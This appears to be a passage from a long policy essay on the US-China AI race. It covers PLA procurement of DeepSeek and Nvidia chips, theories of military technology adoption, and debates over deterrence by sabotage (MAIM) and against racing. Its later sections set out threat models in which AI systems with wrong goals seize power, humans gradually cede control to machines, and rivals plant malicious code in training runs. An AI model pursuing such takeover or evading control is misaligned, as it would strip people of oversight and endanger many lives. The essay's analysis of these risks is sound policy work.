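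The documents also do not show whether anything worked, as Probasco and colleagues say. But the same three researchers made a stronger claim in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article presenting this research to a wider audience. They wrote that their analysis shows "the PLA is delivering", and gave drone swarms under development as an example. Requests and contracts for swarms show only that the PLA wants them and that a supplier has agreed to try to build them.

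Some requests name civilian models. McFaul and Bresnick describe several in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a training ground for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Other units sought DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda.

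The PLA also asks for American chips. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested 16 Nvidia H100s, which Washington does not allow China to buy, to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Sixteen chips fill about two servers, which is enough to run existing models but far too few to train a new frontier model. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the security risk would keep the PLA from relying on American chips. The requests show that some units are willing to rely on them, but not how many units received them.

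McFaul and Bresnick conclude that chip controls would slow the PLA by slowing the companies whose models it uses. This seems right for future models, but controls cannot stop a unit from using a model it has already downloaded, and a model that runs on two servers needs few new chips.

### Military-civil fusion

The use of DeepSeek fits an older policy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms manufacturers to make civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi made central to defence policy, also brings civilian technology into the military. It opens military contracts to civilian companies and universities, so that the PLA can use their inventions and its traditional suppliers face competition. Beijing now uses the term less in public, but its aims for the defence industry appear unchanged. According to CNAS, China argues that this system gives it an advantage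 over the United States.

The contracts offer some support for this. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, won 14 AI contracts in two years, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons. Defense One (2025) reports that a private company has supplied the PLA with a complete military drone, the TB-001.

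State companies still get larger contracts, worth about $747,000 on average against $170,000 for the newer vendors, and some of those vendors may have undisclosed state owners. Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which keeps out start-ups. CSET examined nearly 350 AI-related PLA contracts from 2020 and found that most suppliers were already private companies founded after 2010.

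Fusion is also a doubtful advantage for China, since the Pentagon buys from private AI companies too, and those companies have better models. The two countries may differ more in how easily a company can refuse military work. In early 2026 Washington declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after negotiations failed, which effectively barred the government from using models from one of the best American developers. A Chinese company would find it much harder to set conditions on military use, and the PLA can use an open model without negotiating.

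### What Chinese experts doubt

Takagi concludes that the PLA knows it may be overestimating AI. Writers in the PLA Daily warn that unmanned weapons could escape control, that an enemy could corrupt training data, and that fighting could move faster than political leaders can decide. Some insist that people will always be decisive in war. These writers still favour investing in AI because they expect larger models to develop abilities nobody planned.

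Takagi compares this hope with the theory of Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist of the 1920s who thought that bombing alone could break an enemy's will. He says that no country surrendered because of bombing alone in the Second World War, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Japan's surrender in 1945 is a disputed case, but his point that enemies adapt applies equally to AI. The comparison is less useful as a guide to spending, because every major power needed air power even though it did not win the war alone. An army that expects too much of AI may still end up better equipped than one that expects too little.

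The expectation about larger models has held up better than some of the limits these writers listed in 2023. For example, they complained that ChatGPT could not take in new information, but current models can search for it. Their complaints about military data are less dated, because enemies hide and deceive, which makes the data hard to label for training.

Bresnick found the same worries in 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, of which PLA authors wrote 20 and defence-industry engineers wrote 16. Authors from a naval academy reported that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper. Others thought its exercises were too unlike real combat to train AI for war and Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones. They also thought the PLA lacked common standards and adequate tests for AI weapons. Many doubted that soldiers would trust a system that could not explain its advice.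 Most believed the United States was ahead, and authors at Tsinghua University called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy".

These articles predate the current generation of models, and their writers may not have known about secret work. Engineers who want research money also have a reason to stress what is missing. But criticizing the PLA can damage a career in China, so the published doubts may be milder than private ones. The faults were probably real, because PLA officers and arms engineers described them so specifically.

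The Communist Party's control of the army is a more sensitive subject. Bresnick's survey does not cover it, and the articles he describes are about whether people can control machines. The PLA is the Party's army, and political officers share authority with its commanders. *China's AI Arsenal* says that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and have dismissed a series of senior generals since 2023. Software that sends more information to the top would suit these leaders, but swarms that act without instructions from the centre would not. The PLA also seems to want AI to monitor its own people. Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools that look for gambling and forbidden foreign websites on phones and accounts, possibly those of military personnel. If the Party insists on central approval, the PLA may give up some of the speed that its theorists expect from AI.

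### Open models and scarce chips

Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so anyone can download, change and run them, and Beijing urges industry to use AI widely. Some observers think this reflects a different theory of power, in which a country gains more from having good models in every factory and military unit than from having the single best model. Others think the companies are adapting to a shortage of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the pattern to both industry constraints and government policy.

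China's policy of using AI widely predates its shortage of advanced chips. Its 2017 national AI plan called for AI in military command and equipment, five years before the US chip controls. Chinese companies still seek large-scale computing power. They rent advanced chips abroad, buy Nvidia's when Washington permits it, and train larger models when they can. Releasing models openly also has a commercial motive, because a company with the second-best model can attract users by giving it away.

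Whatever the motive, open models mainly weaken the part of the American plan that uses access to AI as leverage. The benefits Amodei's entente would offer other countries are worth less if those countries can download a good Chinese model for free. Beijing gains little power to coerce them, since it cannot take back a model they already have. Open models also give the PLA useful software cheaply, but an American unit can download the same files.

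## The case that adoption decides, not the best model

Beijing wants good models in every factory and military unit, and several American scholars recommend something similar to Washington. They argue that inventing a technology first has rarely decided the balance of power, because rivals learn of the invention and the advantage passes to whoever uses it best. The atomic bomb comes closest to an exception, but few technologies are as scarce or as destructive. If these scholars are right, the years an army takes to adopt AI matter more than the six-to-nine-month lead of American models.

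### Electricity as a guide to AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gain more from spreading new technology through their economies than from inventing it. He made the same case about AI in *Who will win the AI race?* (Good Authority, 2025). *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) extends the idea to war, treating AI as a general-purpose technology like the steam engine, electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and delivers its full benefit only after people change the things around it.

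Factory electrification shows why adoption takes so long. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little, according to Ding and Dafoe's 2021 draft of *Engines of Power*. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. In the United States, this design did not take off until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

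Armed forces followed a similar path. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible electric currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio, each useful but none decisive. Electricity also made industry more productive, which helped the United States build more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to have similarly large effects that come late and from many different uses. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, those effects might not come until around the 2050s.

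That date rests on a single analogy with electricity, which needed power stations, wires and new machines, whereas software runs on computers that people already own. Pruet and colleagues estimate that one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, although ChatGPT did not exist four years earlier. But an office worker who asks a chatbot to tidy a memo is using AI roughly as the factory owner used his first motor, and the same paper suggests that AI's users may still be at that stage.

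Ding and Dafoe think that the armed forces with the closest ties to a strong civilian industry benefit most from a general-purpose technology, because civilian industry drives its improvement. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. An army that pays so much less than civilian employers cannot keep many electricians of its own, so it needs a large supply of them in the civilian workforce.

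### Russia's radios, 1904 to 1914

Ding and Dafoe use Russia to test their theory because it pioneered one military use of electricity but had a weak electrical industry. In 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia first demonstrated electronic warfare by jamming the radios of Japanese battleships. Ten years later, at Tannenberg in East Prussia, poor communications helped destroy a Russian army.

The Russian military invested in the technology by training scientists, paying for research and foreign travel, subsidising Russian companies and testing their equipment. It did very well in a few specialities. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its mine school.

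However, Russia had no leading electrical companies and bought transformers and measuring instruments abroad. When the First World War stopped these imports, Russian industry could not replace them. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. The Russian army at Tannenberg had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders, and they captured 100,000 Russian soldiers.

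To check whether Russia was simply too poor and badly organised to master any new technology, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, which appeared at about the same time but had few uses outside war. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines. It had 18 before the war and launched the first one that could lay mines. One class of Russian submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there in total. A small group of specialists could run a submarine service, but an army that depended on radio and telephones needed skilled people everywhere.

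These sinkings are few and cover different periods, so they are only rough evidence that the two submarine forces were closely matched. Russia also lost at Tannenberg because its two armies failed to support each other and the Germans moved their troops by rail. The comparison with Britain shows which country electrified faster, but the two were allies, so it cannot show that electrification decided a war between them.

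Tannenberg is also an imperfect guide to competition between the United States and China, which both have large AI industries. Russia struggled partly because it could not get equipment once imports stopped, so a supporter of export controls could reasonably cite the battle as evidence for such controls.

### Cost, organisation and tactics

A strong industry does not guarantee adoption. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

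Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to explain such differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory has two variables, cost and organisational change. Cost depends on unit price and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organisational change is harder for old institutions that define their main task narrowly and seldom experiment.

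Aircraft carriers were expensive and required a navy to reorganise, and most navies never built one. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and many admirals saw aircraft mainly as scouts for battleships. Japan and the United States learned to use carriers as a striking force, and six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs little money but makes veterans' skills less valuable, and Horowitz found that young groups adopted it more readily than old ones. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli disputed this explanation in 2014, arguing that tactical need better explains the adoption of suicide bombing.

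The theory's predictions depend on the kind of AI a military needs. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman 2026), an article by a data scientist and a strategist at the US National Security Agency, reports that the cost of developing a frontier model had risen above $100 million by early 2025. A military that needs its own frontier model therefore has to be rich, but if a model it can download for free is good enough, it needs little money, and the advantage should go to whichever organisation can change fastest.

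Adoption theorists also disagree about who gains. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a weapon. He thought that if commercial companies kept leading its development, AI could spread quickly and narrow the military gap between the United States and China, although the cost of computing might exclude poorer countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning one dynamo does not mean a military has adopted electricity. The disagreement is partly about what counts as having the technology. Models spread quickly, as the PLA's requests for DeepSeek show, but the skill to build them into everyday operations spreads much more slowly.

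In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle studies how armies use the weapons they have, which he calls force employment. He argues that since about 1918 competent armies have survived modern firepower by dispersing, hiding, moving in small groups under covering fire, and defending in depth with reserves. Better weapons are mainly effective against armies that do not do this. He tests the argument on a German offensive in 1918, a British attack in Normandy in 1944 and the 1991 Gulf War. In Normandy the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but could not break through their deep defence.

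Biddle's account of the Gulf War differs from Aschenbrenner's, which credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. For *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle simulated one of the war's tank battles, 73 Easting, on a computer. American losses rose sharply when he corrected the Iraqis' mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and a failure to warn their own troops. They also rose when he removed American technology such as thermal sights. He concluded that the one-sided result required both better technology and a large difference in skill. If so, a big lead in AI would bring an easy victory over an incompetent army, but not necessarily over one that knows how to hide.

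Biddle's evidence comes from land battles between conventional armies, so it has little bearing on a naval war over Taiwan or on cyberattacks. He also assumes that soldiers can still hide. If AI could pick out every vehicle under trees or camouflage, it would defeat the methods that have kept armies alive since 1918. Armies adapted to aircraft, radar and guided weapons, as Biddle would point out, but that does not prove they can always adapt.

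### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why AI helps with some military tasks much more than others. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the data and judgement used with it, just as cheaper cars raise the value of good roads. By judgement, Goldfarb and Lindsay mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much.

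Aircraft maintenance suits AI well. A model can use records from thousands of flights to estimate the chance that a fuel pump will fail on its next flight. Pump failures involve no deliberate deception, and mechanics soon learn whether the prediction was right. The judgement about when to replace the pump is also simple. If an early replacement costs $10,000 and a failure in the air costs $1 million, mechanics should replace the pump when the chance of failure is above 1 percent. More accurate predictions then save money and keep more aircraft flying. War would complicate this, because spare parts run short and pilots fly differently, but the problem would still be fairly well defined.

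Deciding whether an adversary is bluffing is much harder. Suppose China masses ships near Taiwan and threatens to attack unless Washington cancels an arms sale. There are few past crises to learn from, and no two are alike. Beijing would also know that American software was tracking its ships, and could move them to mislead the software. China's leaders might not have decided whether to attack.

Even a good prediction of whether China is bluffing would not settle whether the United States should stand firm. That decision also depends on how much harm giving way to a bluff would do, which no dataset contains. Suppose a model predicts an 80 percent chance of a bluff, and standing firm against a real threat would cause a war that does 100 units of harm. If giving way to a bluff would do only 10 units, the United States should give way unless it is at least 91 percent sure that China is bluffing.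 If giving way would do 50 units, because it would invite more threats, 67 percent is enough and the United States should stand firm.

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT, and their view of prediction now looks somewhat narrow. Language models can draw on general knowledge instead of thousands of labelled examples, and Pruet and colleagues report that AI now forecasts world events about as accurately as experts. Such forecasting should also help in crises, but most of the events used to test it do not involve an opponent trying to fool the forecaster. Coercion depends heavily on guessing what an opponent will do, so a better model may help less with coercion than with keeping aircraft flying.

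Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect each side to attack the other's data and judgement, and they think armed forces using AI will become more complicated and need more people to manage it. Grossman and Goldman argue that AI writes good code partly because the internet is full of code and a programmer can quickly check whether it runs. There is much less good data on war, which they call a fundamental limitation.

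### Models change in months, forces in years

In 2026 a leading model can lose its lead within a few months, but weapons change far more slowly. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a guest at "a bounteous feast" whose "jaw is wired shut". The Cipher Brief concluded in 2026 that a lead of a few months was effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI.

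This does not quite follow, because a lead in models and a difference in adoption speed add together. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, and each country's forces always use the best model their fielding process allows. The delays in this table are invented.

| US delay in fielding | Chinese delay in fielding | Whose forces have the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 36 months | United States, by 7 months |
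| 36 months | 24 months | China, by 5 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | United States, by 7 months |
| 1 month | 24 months | United States, by 30 months |

When fielding a model takes years, one side can easily be a year faster than the other, which outweighs a seven-month lead in models. But if both sides can do it within a month, neither gains much by being faster, and the side with the lead in models has the better software. Slow procurement therefore supports the adoption argument, but the reforms that the argument's supporters want would make the lead more important. When progress accelerates, as in the earlier example of a compounding lead, each month of delay leaves a side further behind, whether the delay comes from a worse model or a slower bureaucracy.

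Nobody seems to have measured these delays for both countries. Ding thinks the United States is better placed because AI skills are spread more widely through its economy. A Cipher Brief article gives a more worrying picture, citing a Stanford ranking that puts the United States only 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 percent. Singapore reaches 61 percent and the United Arab Emirates 54, so the ranking is a poor measure of military power. The article also claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", which is hard to reconcile with the PLA's small contracts and its complaints about paper records. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakened one of the links to civilian industry that Ding's theory depends on.

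Hegseth set a goal of fielding models within 30 days to speed up adoption. In December 2025 he also launched GenAI.mil, which gave military staff access to Google's Gemini, and told them to use it in all their work. Grossman and Goldman object that his strategy concentrates on the newest models and computing power and lacks a process for moving successful experiments into regular use. They think a "good enough" model in the right system is worth more than the best model in a laboratory.

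*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives examples of military AI systems that need little computing power. Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. The dataset does not show that any Chinese weapon can do this, but doing it would not require a frontier model.

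The mismatch between models and weapons is worst where software depends on hardware. Soldiers can switch to a new chatbot overnight, but an aircraft's designers choose its computers years before it flies. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or sensors. The mismatch is smaller for cheap drones that a factory can redesign every few months than for ships or fighters that must serve for decades.

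Faster fielding also leaves less time for testing. If a thorough test takes a year and a better model arrives every four months, commanders must choose between a model they understand and one that is three generations newer. Long procurement has not guaranteed safe software either. Ding traces several accidents, including the 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft by Patriot missiles, partly to choices that developers made long before, in a system that gave military users little say. Faster fielding would make software safer only if users could report faults and get them fixed.

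### Whether AI could do the work of adoption

The most serious objection to the historical analogy is that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing software. Grossman and Goldman list common reasons why military AI projects fail, including poor data, inadequate computing systems, inaccurate models, failure to move a model out of the laboratory, weak integration with other systems, and too little training. Capable AI agents could help with nearly all of these problems. They could clean records, connect old databases, test new software and teach soldiers to use it. If they cut a three-year delay to six months, the historical record would be a poor guide to how long adoption takes.

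Some of the delay in adoption has causes that a better model cannot fix. An AI agent cannot recover data that nobody recorded, or give a commander legal authority to act on its advice. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. He listed clean data, integration, clear authorities and human accountability among the things they need. The naval officers who resisted radio were protecting their own authority, and better radios would not have persuaded them. A government that feared defeat might overrule such officers quickly, but it would then take greater risks with systems it had hardly tested.

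Some uses of AI also need very little adoption. A cyber unit of a few hundred people, or a weapons laboratory with its own computers, can start using a new model without reorganising an army. Frontier models matter most in these areas. Grossman and Goldman reply that smaller models found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, but a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown it exists.

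Ding and Dafoe's own evidence gives this objection some support. Submarines spread much faster than electricity because a navy needed only a small group of specialists to use them. If frontier AI produced a similarly narrow capability, such as a way to disable an enemy's networks, a state could probably adopt it long before AI had transformed the rest of its forces. Leading navies still took about 13 years after the first modern submarine to acquire substantial fleets, but they had to build every boat in a shipyard.

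## The case against racing: mutual sabotage threats and cooperation

If frontier AI could give one country a decisive advantage before its rivals could respond, a rival that expected this would have reason to act early. Two groups of critics build on this point. Both accept much of the case for a US lead, including that superintelligence might bring overwhelming power, but deny that the United States should race to build it. One group expects rivals to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The other argues that a race would probably leave even its winner worse off.

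### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the sabotage idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

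*Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter from Hendrycks's centre, argues that China would want to stop the United States from building superintelligence. If the United States kept control of the system, it could overpower China, and if it lost control, the system would endanger every country. Beijing would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. If Washington believed the threat, it would not try for dominance, and the same reasoning would restrain Beijing.

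MAIM is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Amodei has proposed speed limits on nearly the same activity, full recursive self-improvement, but he would rely on laws to enforce them, whereas MAIM relies on hostile governments.

Under MAIM, a state attacks a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after being attacked. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares such pre-emptive attacks with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had tested a bomb, and decided against it. If the United States held back then, China would need very strong reasons to attack the AI projects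 of a country that can destroy its cities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will behave this way and recommend making the arrangement more stable. Delaney's December 2025 review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps hold. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give the prediction about a 25 percent chance of being right. The figures are one researcher's judgement. But even a six-month delay, his minimum, would use up most of the present US lead, so modest sabotage could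 matter.

### Whether a rival would see the danger in time

Chinese leaders would have to take superintelligence seriously before it existed. According to Delaney, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might also expect their nuclear forces to survive whatever the United States built, which would give them less to fear.

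Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. China would therefore probably have a plan for sabotage, but this does not show that its leaders would risk war over a forecast.

David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short a time for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. Delaney points out that slow progress is also a problem for MAIM, because if China can keep up or steal the models, nobody gains a decisive advantage or has a reason for sabotage. MAIM therefore works only if AI improves at an intermediate speed.

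The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Washington could add chips and hand research over to AI in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

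But everyone would notice a national blackout, while outsiders cannot see how many research decisions people still make inside an AI company. Beijing would need inspectors or well-placed spies to know whether people had stopped making these decisions altogether.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Large AI projects are easy targets for now. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the data centres are too big and give off too much heat for companies to put them underground easily. Most AI companies also have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or claim that it had, so that Washington could not trust its model with military work.

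Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this vulnerability could shrink. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, and companies may learn to spread training across many sites. Sabotage would then delay progress without stopping it. Important projects might also use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. If that ruled out cyberattacks and covert sabotage, China would have to threaten missile strikes, and the Chinese missiles known to reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads.

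Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that stops its project loses about as much as a state whose project an enemy destroys. Suppose Washington values a decisive lead at 100 and sabotage would ruin the project four times out of five. Racing is then worth 20 on average, compared with 0 for stopping. The threat deters only if sabotage would do further harm, such as wrecking other industries or risking war. If that harm came to 30, racing would be worth minus 4 on average.

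Hendrycks and Khoja accept, for the sake of argument, that a state might race anyway. They say the threat of sabotage would still push it towards less dangerous methods, make it spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions to others. These would be benefits, but the race would continue.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because fear of sabotage is enough to deter states. This fits poorly with its claim that early, mild attacks would tell a state it had crossed a line, since a state can't learn what to stop doing from a substation fire with no known cause.

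### The risk of escalation

Delaney lists China's options from mildest to most extreme: cyberattacks, sabotage by hired criminals, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the continent. He thinks China would probably start with the mild ones, which would show it was serious and leave time to negotiate. However, American hawks might refuse to give way, or Washington might think China was bluffing, because many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing. Beijing would probably also have to limit its own AI, since the United States would probably retaliate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself.

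Hendrycks and Khoja reply that competition for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. For example, they argue that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models. They want governments to discuss red lines, agree on steps of escalation and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks in a panic. This argument is convincing if governments would attack anyway. If they would otherwise tolerate a rival's project, as Washington tolerated China's bomb, teaching them to see it as a possible act of war adds a danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether MAIM or a race carries the greater nuclear risk. They worry that a government might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training the most advanced model there.

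MAIM also requires states to leave their AI projects open to attack. Delaney notes that its supporters could build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and choose not to protect AI companies against the most capable foreign hackers. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants much tighter security. Poor security would also let China steal American models, which would shrink the US lead and give China less reason to attack.

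### Why racing might harm the racer

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed. It argues that if both are true, racing exposes the United States to war, loss of control over its AI, and the end of its democracy.

They see the risk of war as a dilemma. If China can steal the results of an American project, it keeps pace and the United States gains no lasting lead. If China cannot steal them, it has a reason to attack. They consider three ways out. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, but electricity use, construction and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could still win, but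 that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

Of the three, the close race looks most like late 2026. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to military action. This is weak evidence, because the players did not risk real losses.

They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but argue that a decisive advantage would make losing control more likely. A system could outclass every other army and AI system only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop and test methods of control. Losing control would also be more dangerous, since a system able to defeat China's armed forces could defeat America's. The present US lead leaves far less time for a safety pause than Aschenbrenner hoped.

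The few people who controlled such a system could threaten democracy, because they would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. Aschenbrenner fears obedient robots in a dictator's hands, but they would obey an American president just as well. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not carry this danger, because nobody could use the bomb to govern the country. Katzke and Futerman suspect that no effective limits on such power are possible. That seems too strong, since Congress could, for example, divide control among several institutions, though a rushed and secret project would make this difficult.

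Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five risks, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals seize power.
- A person or group uses an obedient system to seize power.
- A frightened rival starts a preventive war.
- Rapid changes disrupt one part of society after another until it collapses.
- Competition leads people to hand over control to machines little by little.

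If each of the five risks had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Technical research that made AI do what its makers intend would remove only the risk from AI with the wrong goals, leaving a total of about 19 percent. Reducing the other risks depends largely on laws, treaties and institutions, which take years to build. The risks are probably not fully independent, however, because an AI system that obeys perfectly is also more useful to a would-be dictator.

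Racing would also make technical research less effective. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaced it. A test that finds a model dangerous is useful only if the company can then stop, which is harder when a rival is close behind.

### What depends on a decisive advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage. Such an advantage may require a very large lead, and a country that falls slightly behind can copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work. If the leader loses control of its AI, no country has the advantage. The strength of the case against racing therefore depends on whether winning would bring a decisive advantage.

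| Argument against racing | If a decisive advantage is possible | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will sabotage or attack | Strong, because they could lose their independence | Weak, unless they wrongly believe it is possible |
| People may lose control of AI | Strong, because progress is fast and the system can defeat armies | Weaker, because there is more time and others may be able to resist |
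| A few people could take over at home | Strong | Weaker, though AI still helps with surveillance and propaganda |
| Society may break down or gradually hand over control | Still applies | Still applies |
| The prize may not be worth the risk | Weak for a country sure of keeping control | Strong |

Someone unsure whether winning the AI race would bring a decisive advantage faces serious objections to racing either way. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot give every objection full weight, because the less likely a decisive advantage is, the less reason rivals have to go to war over it. Without a decisive advantage, a government might still advance AI for ordinary economic and military reasons, and the case against that is much weaker.

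The risk of war depends on what leaders believe. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could cause a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. According to the editors' introduction, he considers three ways a leading state could avert an attack: protecting its projects, threatening retaliation, or offering reassurance, for example by sharing technology. Threatening retaliation is hard when the state may not know who attacked it.

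Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the speed of the race. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, so a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one. Brundage thinks speed itself leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a race discourages, but it is still a problem for supporters of MAIM, because a slowdown that rests on threats would lengthen the period of uncertainty.

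### Coercive cooperation

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks a state could pressure its rival into an arrangement that protects both. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he assumes that advanced AI could design and build huge numbers of defensive weapons, and ways for each side to check what the other has. By his rough scoring, two countries with such defences would be almost as well off as if each had won outright. He thinks governments overlook this option because they believe it is impossible, their armed forces plan for victory, and each fears that the other would cheat.

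The country with the lead in AI would probably be best placed to apply the pressure, although Drexler would let either side do it. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat commits a state to a punishment it might not want to carry out, while a warning describes what the state would do anyway in its own interest. For example, Washington could warn Beijing that, without inspections, the US would keep arming because it could not know what China was building.

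Beijing would find it hard to tell this from an attempt at domination. Drexler writes that under deep uncertainty, seeking deterrence becomes "indistinguishable from pursuit of offensive superiority" in practice. He also says that further military preparations would be a natural response if a rival understood mutual security and rejected it, but a state that wanted to dominate would say the same. Amodei's entente also promised benefits to its rivals, and it started from military superiority.

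The terms of the deal would give Beijing better evidence of Washington's intentions. If Washington opened its data centres and limited its offensive weapons at the same time as China, it would give up secrecy and weapons that an aggressor would want to keep. Asking China to go first would look like a demand for surrender. Even defensive weapons could alarm China, because a country that can stop most incoming missiles can attack more safely. Drexler hopes that open AI analysis would persuade both sides that the arrangement is safe, but Beijing would presumably trust only an analysis it had run itself.

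### Restraint by one side

Supporters of a US lead have a strong reply to these arguments. If the United States holds back and China does not, China gets whatever advantage there is to gain. People could lose control of a Chinese superintelligence as easily as an American one, so the United States would avoid few of the dangers by stopping alone.

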